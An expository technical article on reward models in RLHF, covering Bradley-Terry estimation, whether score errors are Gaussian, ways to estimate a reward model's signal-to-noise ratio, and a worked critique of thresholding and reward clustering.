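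The Bradley-Terry model can meet these conditions when people use it to rank chatbots. Sun and colleagues describe a public arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical reward-modelling dataset, by contrast, has N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears only once. Estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N·log N comparisons. With one comparison per response, maximum likelihood would put each winner infinitely far above its loser.

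Reward models avoid this by describing each response with a list of features and learning a function from features to scores, instead of estimating each score separately. A label on one pair therefore affects the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that as the number of labels grows, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, and over most of the feature space the differences between scores approach the differences in true utility. Their theorem assumes that true utility is a smooth function of the features, that few comparisons are extremely lopsided, that the network has a suitable size and bounded weights, and that training comes close to the best possible fit.

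The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The main factor in the bound shrinks as n^(−k/(k + d)), where n is the number of labels, d is the number of features, and k is larger when the utility function is smoother and lopsided pairs are rarer. With 2,000 features and a k of 4, a thousand times as many labels would reduce this factor by only 1.4%, and the bound's logarithmic factors would grow by more than that. Real reward models probably do better than this worst case, because quality is unlikely to depend on 2,000 features in unrelated ways.

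The theorem also has a caveat for pairs that are far apart in reward, where a small error in the predicted probability can become a large error in the score difference. The conversion divides the probability error by p(1 − p), which is close to zero when annotators almost always agree.

| True gap | Chance that annotators prefer the better response | Error in the gap per unit of error in probability |
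|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |

At a gap of 5, the better response has about an even chance of winning 100 out of 100 comparisons, and if it does, the labels put no upper limit on the gap. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are relatively close in reward. The same problem is a reason to doubt the Gaussian model's assumption that the error spread is the same at every level of quality. Very good and very bad responses may have less accurate scores than average ones, unless the training data link them to the rest through a chain of closer comparisons.

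The theorem bounds the size of the errors but gives no information about the shape of their distribution. Even a large-sample proof that the errors were normal would not justify the Gaussian model, because it would describe how the estimate varies when developers collect new labels and train again. The Gaussian model describes one trained network's errors across many responses. Suppose a reward model's final layer multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds up the results. After training, each weight has a fixed error, and the score error for a response is the sum of these weight errors, each multiplied by the response's value for that feature. Whether this sum is roughly normal across responses depends on how the features vary, regardless of how the weight errors arose.

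### Many small influences

The central limit theorem provides a better argument for assuming Gaussian errors. A sum of many independent influences is approximately normal if none of them dominates, which is why adult height is roughly normal within each sex. The error in a response's score might likewise be the sum of small effects from its length, tone, vocabulary, formatting and hundreds of features that have no name.

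This argument at least concerns the right distribution, because it is about differences between responses. But reward models often violate its conditions. Text features are correlated, and some have large effects, like the hedging phrase that Fein and colleagues added to correct answers. If a fifth of the good responses to a prompt begin with such a phrase and lose several points for it, those responses' scores will form a second hump below the main one.

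The Wimbledon prompt may be a real example of an error with one large influence. ArmoRM gave the two singles champions 0.074 and 0.084, and the four doubles champions between 0.031 and 0.048. Six answers are too few to establish the shape of a distribution, but the gap between the groups looks more like the effect of one large influence, perhaps fame, than of many small ones. Viswanathan and colleagues also deliberately built reward models with a single strong influence, by mixing labels that favoured correct answers with labels that favoured hedged language. They describe the strength of the hedging preference as corresponding to the range of the score error. The shape of that error's distribution depends on how much the responses hedge.

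Even when the conditions hold, the central limit theorem is most accurate near the middle of the distribution. For example, the sum of 30 independent influences, each with a strongly skewed exponential distribution, falls within one standard deviation of its mean about 69% of the time, compared with 68% for a Gaussian variable. But it lands more than four standard deviations above its mean about once in 2,600 draws, compared with once in 31,600 for a Gaussian. An analyst could easily miss this difference in a histogram, but it matters because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both favour responses with unusually high scores.

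### Convenience

Much of the appeal of Gaussian errors is mathematical. They give a one-line formula for accuracy and let a single ratio summarise the reward model. Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the normal distribution also has the highest entropy, so it adds the least information beyond those two numbers. This makes it a reasonable choice when nothing else is known about the errors, but it is not evidence that the errors are normal.

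Assuming Gaussian errors for convenience does little harm when a result also holds for other distributions. Sun and colleagues use a Gaussian example to argue that comparing responses to different prompts gives more accurate labels, since such responses differ more in utility. They then prove the result for a broad class of symmetric distributions with a single peak. Viswanathan and colleagues first prove that rounding scores into a few levels can improve a reward model when errors are uniform and bounded, and then show that it still helps when errors are Gaussian. Agreement between two very different distributions is good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. A numerical prediction about the best of 1,000 responses is more sensitive to the assumption, because it depends directly on how often large errors occur.

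### Measured scores

The remaining argument is empirical. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran an early test of whether reward models' scores are heavy-tailed, because their theorems show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Their plots also bear on whether the scores are normal, which is a stronger property than not being heavy-tailed.

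They examined a small OpenAssistant reward model built on the language model Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, each starting with five random tokens.

The small model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. So did Starling's scores for Llama's text, although the histogram leaned to the left. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a slight right skew and heavier tails than a normal distribution. One outlier may have indicated a heavy tail, but another diagnostic was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the result for Llama's text because nobody would start from a language model that produces random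 tokens. They also searched for the sequences Starling would score highest. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

A normal distribution of scores does not prove that the errors are normal, because a score combines utility and error. Suppose that the utility part of the score is normal with a standard deviation of 3 and that the error adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The error is far from normal, but the scores would still look normal when plotted. Their excess kurtosis (a standard measure of departure from normality) is only −0.02, and the standard error of that measure with 16,000 samples is about 0.04.

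The inference is even weaker if errors depend on utility, which Kwa and colleagues think likely, because errors can then cancel unusual features of the utility distribution. They accept that light-tailed scores could be the sum of a heavy-tailed utility and a heavy-tailed error, but they consider this unusual and treat light-tailed scores as a strong indication of light-tailed errors. That is reasonable for tails, but it gives less support to the claim that errors follow a specific distribution such as the Gaussian.

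The Gaussian model describes many responses to one prompt, but Llama's 16,000 texts had random beginnings, so their scores mix differences between prompts with differences between responses. A sample of that size also contains very few scores more than about four standard deviations from the mean, and a strongly optimised policy may reach scores beyond that range.

The random sequences come closer to isolating the error. Nearly all of them are equally useless gibberish, so true utility can explain little of the variation in their scores, and the rest is mostly error. On this reading, the random sequences, which are the ambiguous case, give the most direct evidence about Starling's errors, although no useful language model would write such text.

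## Estimating the signal-to-noise ratio of a real reward model

To calculate ρ for a prompt, a developer needs the signal gap s and the error spread σ, and preference labels provide neither. Some reward models output a spread along with each score, but that spread measures variation in annotators' judgements rather than errors in the scores, and preference labels don't determine its size.

### What preference labels cannot reveal

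An ordinary reward model gives each response one number. A mean-and-variance model, also called a Gaussian reward model, gives each response a mean m and a standard deviation v. It treats the utility that an annotator perceives as a random draw from the normal distribution with those values. This is the Thurstone model with a separate noise level for each response, so the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

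P(a preferred) = Φ((m_a − m_b)/√(v_a² + v_b²))

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that these probabilities do not determine the means and standard deviations. If we multiply every mean and standard deviation by a positive constant k, the numerator becomes k(m_a − m_b) and the denominator becomes √(k²v_a² + k²v_b²) = k√(v_a² + v_b²). The k cancels, so every choice probability stays the same. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in m_a − m_b.

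For example, a model with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 predicts that annotators will choose the better response 76% of the time. A model with means of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 10 predicts the same percentage, so we cannot distinguish the two models using preference labels, however many we collect.

The constant k can even differ between prompts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A model could triple the means and standard deviations on every medical question and fit the labels equally well, so a larger v on one prompt than on another doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement. A single comparison also depends on the two variances only through their sum, v_a² + v_b², so it can't show which response divides opinion.

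The Bradley-Terry model avoids the scaling problem by fixing the size of the noise, which leaves only the additive constant undetermined. But it can then represent disagreement only as a smaller score gap. If annotators split 60 to 40, the fitted gap is the same whether they all found the responses nearly equal or strongly disagreed about which was better.

Mean-and-variance models were in use before this proof. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used one to look for hidden context, meaning anything that influences the labels but is not part of the reward model's input. Their dataset, HH-RLHF, contains some comparisons that annotators judged on helpfulness and others that they judged on harmlessness, and an ordinary reward model isn't told which is which. They measured the share of the variation in utility that the predicted means explain:

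r² = Var(m)/(Var(m) + average v²)

This share was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for one trained on both. Mixing the two objectives left much more variation unexplained, as expected. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by one constant does not affect r², but adding a different constant to the means on each prompt would raise it, and the model would fit the labels equally well. The drop to 0.53 is good evidence of hidden context, but the exact values depend partly on which constants the network happened to learn for each prompt.

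The variance was also useful for cautious scoring. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. The mean-and-variance model did so on 30.5% when they scored responses by the mean, and on 20.3% when they used the first percentile of the predicted distribution, so predicting a variance helped only when the scoring rule penalised it.

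### Fixing the scale with two anchors

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds labels on single responses to remove the ambiguity. Each label records whether the perceived utility of a response reaches a fixed threshold, or anchor. With a lower threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂, the probabilities of reaching them are

q₁ = Φ((m − t₁)/v) and q₂ = Φ((m − t₂)/v)

Let z₁ and z₂ be the values of Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then m − t₁ = v·z₁ and m − t₂ = v·z₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes m and gives

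v = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + v·z₁

Suppose 84% of annotators place a response above a threshold of −1, and 50% place it above a threshold of 1. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so v is 2 and m is 1. With only the lower threshold, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would fit the 84% equally well.

The thresholds also set the units, so if the developer doubled both, every mean and standard deviation would double too. Their placement affects accuracy. If they are close together, q₁ and q₂ are nearly equal, and a small error in either causes a large error in v. If they are extreme, almost every response falls on the same side, and the labels provide little information.

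In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the anchored model recovered both. It still outperformed an unanchored Gaussian model when up to 40% of the anchor labels were corrupted.

Real preference datasets rarely include such labels, so the paper derived them from scores that a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model gave the responses. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. The table gives the resulting accuracy on RewardBench for language models with 3 billion or 8 billion parameters.

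| Training data and model size | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |

Anchors helped a great deal on MultiPref, where the unanchored models were weak, but hardly helped the larger model on HelpSteer2. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the smaller MultiPref model scored 58.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors, lower than the 59.3% it scored with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The anchored models did better overall when used to select among up to 64 responses and to train a policy, with a larger reward model judging quality.

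It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from fixing the scale and how much from copying a better judge. The Skywork model that supplied the anchors scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above the models that learned from it, and the baselines had no access to its judgements. The theory also assumes that each anchor label is a random draw of perceived utility. If a machine judge always gives a response the same score, its labels are not random draws, and the model learns how unpredictable the judge's scores are rather than how much people disagree.

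Even a perfect estimate of v would describe noise in the labels, not the error spread σ. Banerjee and colleagues used another measure of human disagreement that has the same limitation. They asked language models for the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text, then calculated the variance as the squared width of that range divided by 12, which assumes that every score in the range is equally likely.

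### Which variance each method measures

| Method | What varies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance model | Annotators' perceptions of one response | Errors in the reward model's scores |
| Scores of responses of known quality | Equally good responses, scored by one model | Little, if the quality labels are accurate |
| Converting benchmark accuracy | Benchmark responses, scored by one model | Differences between prompts |
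| Ensemble of retrained models | Models scoring the same response | Errors that all the models share |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Randomly altered copies of one model scoring the same response | Errors that the alterations leave unchanged |

The most direct method follows the definition of ρ. A developer samples many responses to one prompt from the language model in use, has a reliable judge sort them into good and bad, and scores them all. The difference between the two average scores estimates s, and the pooled standard deviation within the groups estimates σ. With n₁ good responses and n₀ bad ones, the standard error of the resulting ratio is approximately

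√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀ + ρ²/(2(n₁ + n₀)))

For a true ratio of 2, the standard error is about 0.24 with 50 good and 50 bad responses, and 0.36 with 10 good and 90 bad. It depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so hard prompts, which yield few good responses, need larger samples.

Sorting mistakes bias the estimate downwards. If 10% of the responses in each group belong in the other, the measured gap shrinks by a fifth and each group's spread grows, so a true ratio of 2 appears to be about 1.4. A larger sample does not correct this. The method is therefore easiest to use when a program can check the answers, but developers have the least need for a reward model in those cases.

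Benchmark accuracy is much cheaper to obtain. If every prompt had the same ratio, the 94% that Viswanathan and colleagues cite for the best reward models on the first RewardBench would imply

ρ = √2·Φ⁻¹(0.94) ≈ 2.2

An accuracy one percentage point higher or lower would move the estimate by about 0.12. Errors in the benchmark's labels matter more. If 3% of the labels were wrong, independently of the reward model's mistakes, the true accuracy would be about 97% and ρ would be 2.6.

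The weakest assumption in this calculation is that all prompts are alike. A reward model would also score 94% if it ranked 88% of the pairs perfectly and guessed on the other 12%, and no prompt would then have a ratio of 2.2.

The estimated ratio also depends on the benchmark's format. Most of RewardBench 2 requires a reward model to score one good response above three bad ones, which is harder than winning a single comparison. Its top score of 84% would correspond to a ratio of 1.4 if it were pairwise accuracy, but it corresponds to about 2.1 if we treat it as the chance that a good response outscores three independent bad ones.

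Different benchmarks can give very different signal-to-noise ratios for the same reward model. The Skywork model that supplied the anchor labels scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE-P, which convert to ratios of 2.1 and 0.6. The human choices in PPE-P are themselves noisy, and its pairs may be closer in quality. A developer who wants to predict best-of-N selection on real traffic has no strong reason to use either ratio.

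### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of reward models that developers train on the same task with different random seeds and sometimes different samples of the labels. *RewardUQ* uses the usual estimate of uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the K models' scores for one response:

√(Σ(r_k − r̄)²/(K − 1))

Here r_k is the score from model k and r̄ is the average over the models. To compare this with σ, split the error of model k on a response into a part B that all the models share and a part E_k of its own:

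r_k = s·u + d + B + E_k

B cancels in r_k − r̄, so the ensemble's standard deviation reflects only E_k, whereas σ reflects both parts. If they are unrelated, then

σ² = Var(B) + Var(E_k)

Suppose the signal gap is 9, the shared error has a standard deviation of 4 and the separate errors have a standard deviation of 2. A developer who used the ensemble's spread in place of σ would calculate a ratio of 4.5 and expect 99.9% pairwise accuracy. The true error spread is about 4.5, so the ratio is 2 and the accuracy is 92%.

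An ensemble can also overstate the error. If each model adds its own constant to every score on a prompt, the models' scores for each response can differ widely, but the constants don't change the ranking or σ. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before comparing the models removes these constants. One of the ensembles in *RewardUQ* limits them during training, with a penalty that pushes the two scores in each labelled pair to add up to zero.

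Ensembles usually have few models, so they give only a rough estimate of the variance of a response's scores. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), an earlier account of the ten-model experiment, reported that the variance of the ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14 across responses. If the scores were normal and every response had the same true variance, 95% of the estimates would still range from 0.3 to 2.1 times the true value. Much of the reported range could therefore be chance rather than real differences in how certain the scores are.

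The design also guarantees a large shared component. Each of the ten models adds only 2,048 weights to the frozen network. If that network's features do not distinguish a confident wrong answer from a correct one, none of the ten models can either. When the whole network is retrained for each model, the members of the ensemble share less, but they still learn from the same labels and usually start from the same pretrained language model.

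Statistical theory can estimate a similar uncertainty without retraining. A Laplace approximation measures how quickly the fit to the labels worsens as the weights move away from their trained values, and treats the weights as uncertain in directions where the fit hardly worsens. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives large-sample confidence bounds for rewards while allowing annotators to differ in reliability. Both approaches estimate the uncertainty in the scores that comes from having limited labels, but neither detects a bias that would remain with more labels of the same kind.

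*RewardUQ* includes a test that can expose errors shared by the models in an ensemble. The test builds an interval around each score from the estimated uncertainty, calls a ranking confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap, and counts how often confident rankings are wrong. If all the models give high scores to responses with the same fault, they will agree closely on the wrong ranking and add to this count.

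Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. The developer scores a response several times, with different random units switched off each time, and uses the standard deviation of the scores to estimate uncertainty. If the network was trained with dropout, there is a theoretical argument that this spread approximates the uncertainty in its weights. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that reward models usually are not trained with dropout, so they treat the result as a useful but inexact estimate.

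The spread also depends on the fraction of units the developer switches off, which Viswanathan and colleagues set at 2%. In a single linear layer, the variance that dropout adds is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is that fraction, so raising p from 2% to 10% would multiply the standard deviation by 2.3 without changing the reward model's errors. Dividing the signal gap by a dropout spread therefore does not give ρ unless someone first calibrates the spread against responses of known quality.

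Viswanathan and colleagues use dropout to group responses with similar scores, and they tested whether more samples from Skywork V1 improved the groups. The average of two quality measures was 70.8% with 3 samples, 70.9% with 4, 70.7% with 8 and 70.9% with 12, so four samples did as well as twelve.

Four samples still give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the scores are normal, a standard deviation estimated from four of them is typically off by about 40%, compared with about 20% for twelve. The grouping apparently works without an accurate value. The test may also have been unable to show much of a difference, because in the paper's main comparison the unprocessed scores reached 70.8% and grouping with four samples reached 74.9%.

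Averaging four dropout scores for each response, without grouping, gave 70.7%, as we would expect if most of the error is a fixed function of the response.

### An estimate from eight answers

The Wimbledon example is small enough to work through by hand. Viswanathan and colleagues list these ArmoRM scores for the eight answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | 0.084 |
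| Simona Halep | Yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | 0.042 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | No | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | 0.031 |

The correct answers average 0.0518 and the wrong ones 0.0330, so the estimated signal gap is 0.0188. For the pooled spread, add up the squared distances of the scores from their own group's average. The total is 0.002465 for the correct answers and 0.000008 for the wrong ones. Dividing the sum by 6, which is the number of scores minus the two averages, gives a variance of 0.000412 and an error spread of 0.0203. The estimated ratio is therefore

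ρ ≈ 0.0188/0.0203 ≈ 0.93

The Gaussian formula then predicts a pairwise accuracy of Φ(0.93/√2), or 74%. The eight answers form twelve pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in nine pairs and lower in two, and the remaining pair, Cabal and Hingis, is tied. The observed accuracy is 75%, or 79% if the tie counts as half a win. Viswanathan and colleagues report 58.3% because they count a win only if the scores differ by more than 0.008. With that margin, the formula predicts 65%.

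The close match at zero margin is weak support for the model because the prediction and the observation come from the same eight scores. The twelve pairs also reuse those scores, so they are not twelve independent tests.

The scores also appear to violate the assumption of equal spread, though two wrong answers give almost no evidence about their spread. The standard deviation is 0.0222 for the correct answers and 0.0028 for the wrong ones, a ratio of about eight. If the true spreads were equal and the errors normal, a ratio at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Giving each group its own spread raises the predicted accuracy to 80%.

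The estimate of ρ is similarly uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.85 and a rough 95% interval from −0.7 to 2.6. That range corresponds to pairwise accuracies from 31% to 97%, so we cannot conclude from the eight scores that ArmoRM tends to score correct answers to this question above wrong ones.

The list is not a random sample either, because it includes each champion once, whereas a language model would probably name Djokovic much more often than Farah. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 55 correct and 55 wrong answers to this one question. Many of the correct answers would have to repeat the same few names in different wordings. If the reward model gives these rewordings similar scores, they would add little information.

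## Equally good responses and the case for coarser scores

A reward model can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still score the right answers very differently. ArmoRM gave Djokovic 0.084 and Cabal 0.031, although both names answer the Wimbledon question correctly. Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to responses of equal true utility. Almost any continuous score has this fault, because two responses almost never get exactly the same score. They propose making the scores coarser, so that similar scores become equal.

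### Discriminative ability and specificity

To measure oversensitivity, we need to decide how small a score difference must be to count as a tie. Call this tolerance ε. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal responses wins by more than the tolerance:

D(ε) = P(r(a) − r(b) > ε, given u(a) > u(b))

Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get scores within the tolerance:

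Spec(ε) = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b))

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. The eight Wimbledon answers form 16 pairs of equal utility, 15 between champions and one between the two wrong answers. ArmoRM's scores tie in three of these pairs with a tolerance of 0.008, so its specificity is 19%. Viswanathan and colleagues report a specificity of 25% and a discriminative ability of 83% for Skywork V1 with a tolerance of 3 points. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability.

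*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines accuracy as the share of all pairs whose scores and utilities have the same order, ties included. Viswanathan and colleagues show that this accuracy is an average of discriminative ability and specificity at zero tolerance, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs. Only 12 of the 28 Wimbledon pairs are unequal, so a reward model that ranked all 12 correctly but never gave a tie would have an accuracy of 43%. One that gave every answer the same score would reach 57%.

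### Errors too small to overlap

The case for coarser scores is clearest when errors are bounded. The uniform errors described earlier lie between −s/2 and s/2, so the two groups never overlap. Discriminative ability at zero tolerance is therefore 100%, but specificity at zero tolerance is 0% because two good responses still get different scores.

It helps to express the tolerance as a fraction of the signal gap, so that ε = 0.5 means half the distance between the average good and bad scores. The difference between two uniform errors has a triangular distribution, and the area in the corner of that triangle gives

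D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2 and Spec(ε) = ε(2 − ε)

Viswanathan and colleagues use the average of the two measures as a combined score. It is highest at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 78%, specificity is 89% and the average is 83%.

A threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores does much better. If we replace every score above it with 1 and every other score with 0, all good responses get 1 and all bad ones get 0, so both measures are 100%. The threshold loses no information about utility here because score differences within a group contain none.

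### Gaussian errors

Gaussian errors make the two groups overlap, so no threshold can separate them perfectly. The score difference between a good and a bad response, which is normal with mean s and standard deviation σ√2, exceeds the tolerance εs with probability

D_raw(ε) = Φ((s − εs)/(σ√2)) = Φ(ρ(1 − ε)/√2)

For two equally good responses the mean difference is zero, and the probability that it lies between −εs and εs is

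Spec_raw(ε) = 2Φ(ερ/√2) − 1

Now put a threshold at the midpoint, d + s/2, which is ρ/2 error spreads from each group's average. A good response lands above it with probability Φ(ρ/2), and a bad one lands below it with the same probability. The thresholded scores rank an unequal pair correctly only if both events occur, so

D_thresholded = Φ(ρ/2)²

Two equally good responses get different labels if exactly one of them lands on the wrong side. This can happen in two ways, each with probability Φ(ρ/2)Φ(−ρ/2), so

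Spec_thresholded = 1 − 2Φ(ρ/2)Φ(−ρ/2)

Labels of 0 and 1 can only differ by 0 or 1, so every tolerance ε below 1 gives the same result and neither formula contains ε. The table compares the raw and thresholded scores for ratios of 2 and 4. The highest tolerance listed for each ratio gives the raw scores their best average.

| ρ | Scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
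| 2 | Raw, ε = 0 | 92% | 0% | 46% |
| 2 | Raw, ε = 0.5 | 76% | 52% | 64% |
| 2 | Raw, ε = 0.85 | 59% | 77% | 68% |
| 2 | Thresholded | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| 4 | Raw, ε = 0 | 99.8% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | Raw, ε = 0.5 | 92% | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | Raw, ε = 0.59 | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| 4 | Thresholded | 96% | 96% | 96% |

With a ratio of 4, thresholding does better than the raw scores on both measures at the two higher tolerances. With a ratio of 2, it does better on both only for tolerances between about 0.61 and 0.78. At ε = 0.5 it loses five points of discriminative ability but gains 21 points of specificity, and at ε = 0.85 the raw scores have higher specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that thresholding always gives higher specificity for tolerances up to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

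### The theorem and its proof

The paper's main theorem for Gaussian errors is that thresholding at the midpoint gives a higher average of discriminative ability and specificity than the raw scores, for every ρ > 0 and every 0 ≤ ε < 1.

The proof first finds the tolerance at which thresholding has the smallest advantage. Raising the tolerance slightly turns some correct rankings into ties, which lowers the raw average, and brings more equal pairs within the tolerance, which raises it. The two effects balance at

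ε* = 1/2 + (2 log 2)/ρ²

The raw average rises with the tolerance up to ε* and falls beyond it, so if thresholding wins at ε*, it wins at every tolerance. When ρ is less than about 1.67, ε* is above 1, so thresholding's advantage is smallest at the top of the allowed range.

It remains to show that this smallest advantage is positive for every ρ, which Viswanathan and colleagues do in three ranges:

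- For ρ up to 1.67, they use calculus to show that the advantage falls to a minimum of about 0.012, near ρ = 1.2, and then rises.
- For ρ of 4.2 or more, standard bounds on the tails of the normal distribution are enough.
- Between 1.67 and 4.2 those bounds are too loose, so they divide the range into seven intervals and calculate a lower bound on each. The smallest is 0.0053.

So the advantage can be as small as 1.2 percentage points. With any fixed tolerance above zero, it shrinks towards zero as ρ grows, because the raw scores approach perfection too. With zero tolerance, it grows towards 50 points, because the raw scores have zero specificity however accurate they are.

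### What the average rewards

The theorem is correct, but its importance depends on whether the average is a good measure of a reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues do not report the calculations below, which apply their formulas to some revealing cases.

If a reward model's scores are pure noise, ρ is 0. At zero tolerance, the raw scores rank half of the unequal pairs correctly and tie none of the equal ones, for an average of 0.25. A threshold through the middle of the noise labels responses at random, so it ranks a quarter of the unequal pairs correctly and ties half of the equal ones, for an average of 0.375. The average rises by half, although neither the raw scores nor the labels contain any information about quality. The theorem covers only ratios above 0, but the same thing happens when ρ is tiny.

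A constant score does better still. It ties every equal pair but never ranks an unequal pair correctly, so its average is 0.5. Thresholded scores beat that only if Φ(ρ/2) is greater than 2/3, which requires a ρ above about 0.86. At that ρ, the raw scores have a pairwise accuracy of 73%, so many informative reward models would do worse than a constant after thresholding. At zero tolerance, the raw scores do worse than a constant at every ρ, even when they rank 99.8% of unequal pairs correctly.

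These results follow from how the two measures count ties. A tie between equal responses counts as a success, and a tie between unequal responses counts as a failure, just like a reversed ranking, though a tie does less harm than a reversal. With a ratio of 2, thresholding ranks 71% of unequal pairs correctly, ties 27% and reverses 2.5%, whereas the raw scores rank 92% correctly and reverse 8%.

One way to compare them is to give each tie half credit, which is what a user would get on average by tossing a coin. The thresholded scores' ranking accuracy is then

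Φ(ρ/2)² + Φ(ρ/2)Φ(−ρ/2) = Φ(ρ/2)

Thresholding the scores always lowers ranking accuracy, from Φ(ρ/√2) to Φ(ρ/2), which is equivalent to dividing the signal-to-noise ratio ρ by √2. At a ratio of 2, accuracy falls from 92% to 84%.

The equal weighting matters too. If half of the responses are good, half of all pairs are equal, and the average is the same as accuracy over all pairs. If only a tenth are good, 82% of pairs are equal, and a constant score counts as accurate on all of them. With many levels of utility, equal pairs are rarer and specificity should count for less. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and zero tolerance, thresholding does better only if specificity gets at least 23% of the weight.

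Researchers who evaluate machine translation had the same problem earlier. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) judged automatic translation metrics against expert human ratings as the standard. The experts' ratings tied for 53% of the English-German pairs, mostly because neither translation had errors. The paper therefore gave metrics credit for correctly predicted ties and, for each metric, counted scores within a tolerance as tied, choosing the tolerance that maximised accuracy. A constant metric, which predicts a tie for every pair, scored 0.534, level with the weakest real metric, and the best real metric scored only 0.605.

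They also found that treating ties as mistakes is unfair to coarse scores. Under one older statistic, which ranges from −1 to 1, a metric called MaTESe scored −0.459, largely because it tied 72% of pairs. Breaking those ties at random raised its score to about 0.15. They advise looking separately at how well a metric predicts ties and how well it ranks unequal pairs. This seems right for reward models too, because averaging the two results would hide the difference between them.

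### What a threshold discards

Statisticians in other fields have long objected to turning continuous measurements into categories. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* warns against the common practice of splitting people into "high" and "low" groups at the median. The objection applies to Gaussian reward errors but not to the bounded errors described above, where the threshold recovers the true utility exactly.

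In the earlier example with a ratio of 2, a score just above the midpoint of −15 is almost no evidence that an answer is good, while a score of −5 multiplies the odds that it is good by about 55. Thresholding gives both answers a 1, which multiplies the odds by 5.3, so a developer who keeps only the labels cannot tell the two answers apart. When the scores of good and bad answers overlap, the score differences that make a reward model oversensitive when it compares two good answers also help it separate good answers from bad ones.

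A developer who knows the parameters of the Gaussian model could instead replace each score with the probability that the response is good. If good and bad responses are equally common, scores of −15, −10 and −5 become 50%, 88% and 98%. This keeps the ranking but shrinks the differences between responses that are probably good. It does not produce exact ties, and the probabilities are only as reliable as the Gaussian model.

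Finding the midpoint threshold also requires knowing the average scores of good and bad responses to the prompt. Developers usually don't know these averages, and if they could sort responses into good and bad, they would hardly need the reward model. The median score is a workable substitute only if about half of the responses are good. If a tenth are good and ρ is 4, 44% of the bad responses score above the median, and discriminative ability drops from 96% to 56%.

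### Reward clustering

Viswanathan and colleagues' practical method, reward clustering, avoids the need to know the class averages. It groups the scores within a batch of responses to one prompt as follows:

1. Score each response several times with Monte Carlo dropout, to estimate how uncertain its score is.
2. For each pair of responses, treat the two scores as independent normal variables and calculate the probability that they differ by less than a chosen distance Δ.
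3. Start with every response in its own cluster and keep merging the most similar clusters, as long as every pair within a merged cluster has a probability above a chosen level p*.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and give them consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂ and dropout standard deviations v₁ and v₂, the probability in the second step is

Φ((Δ − (r₁ − r₂))/√(v₁² + v₂²)) − Φ((−Δ − (r₁ − r₂))/√(v₁² + v₂²))

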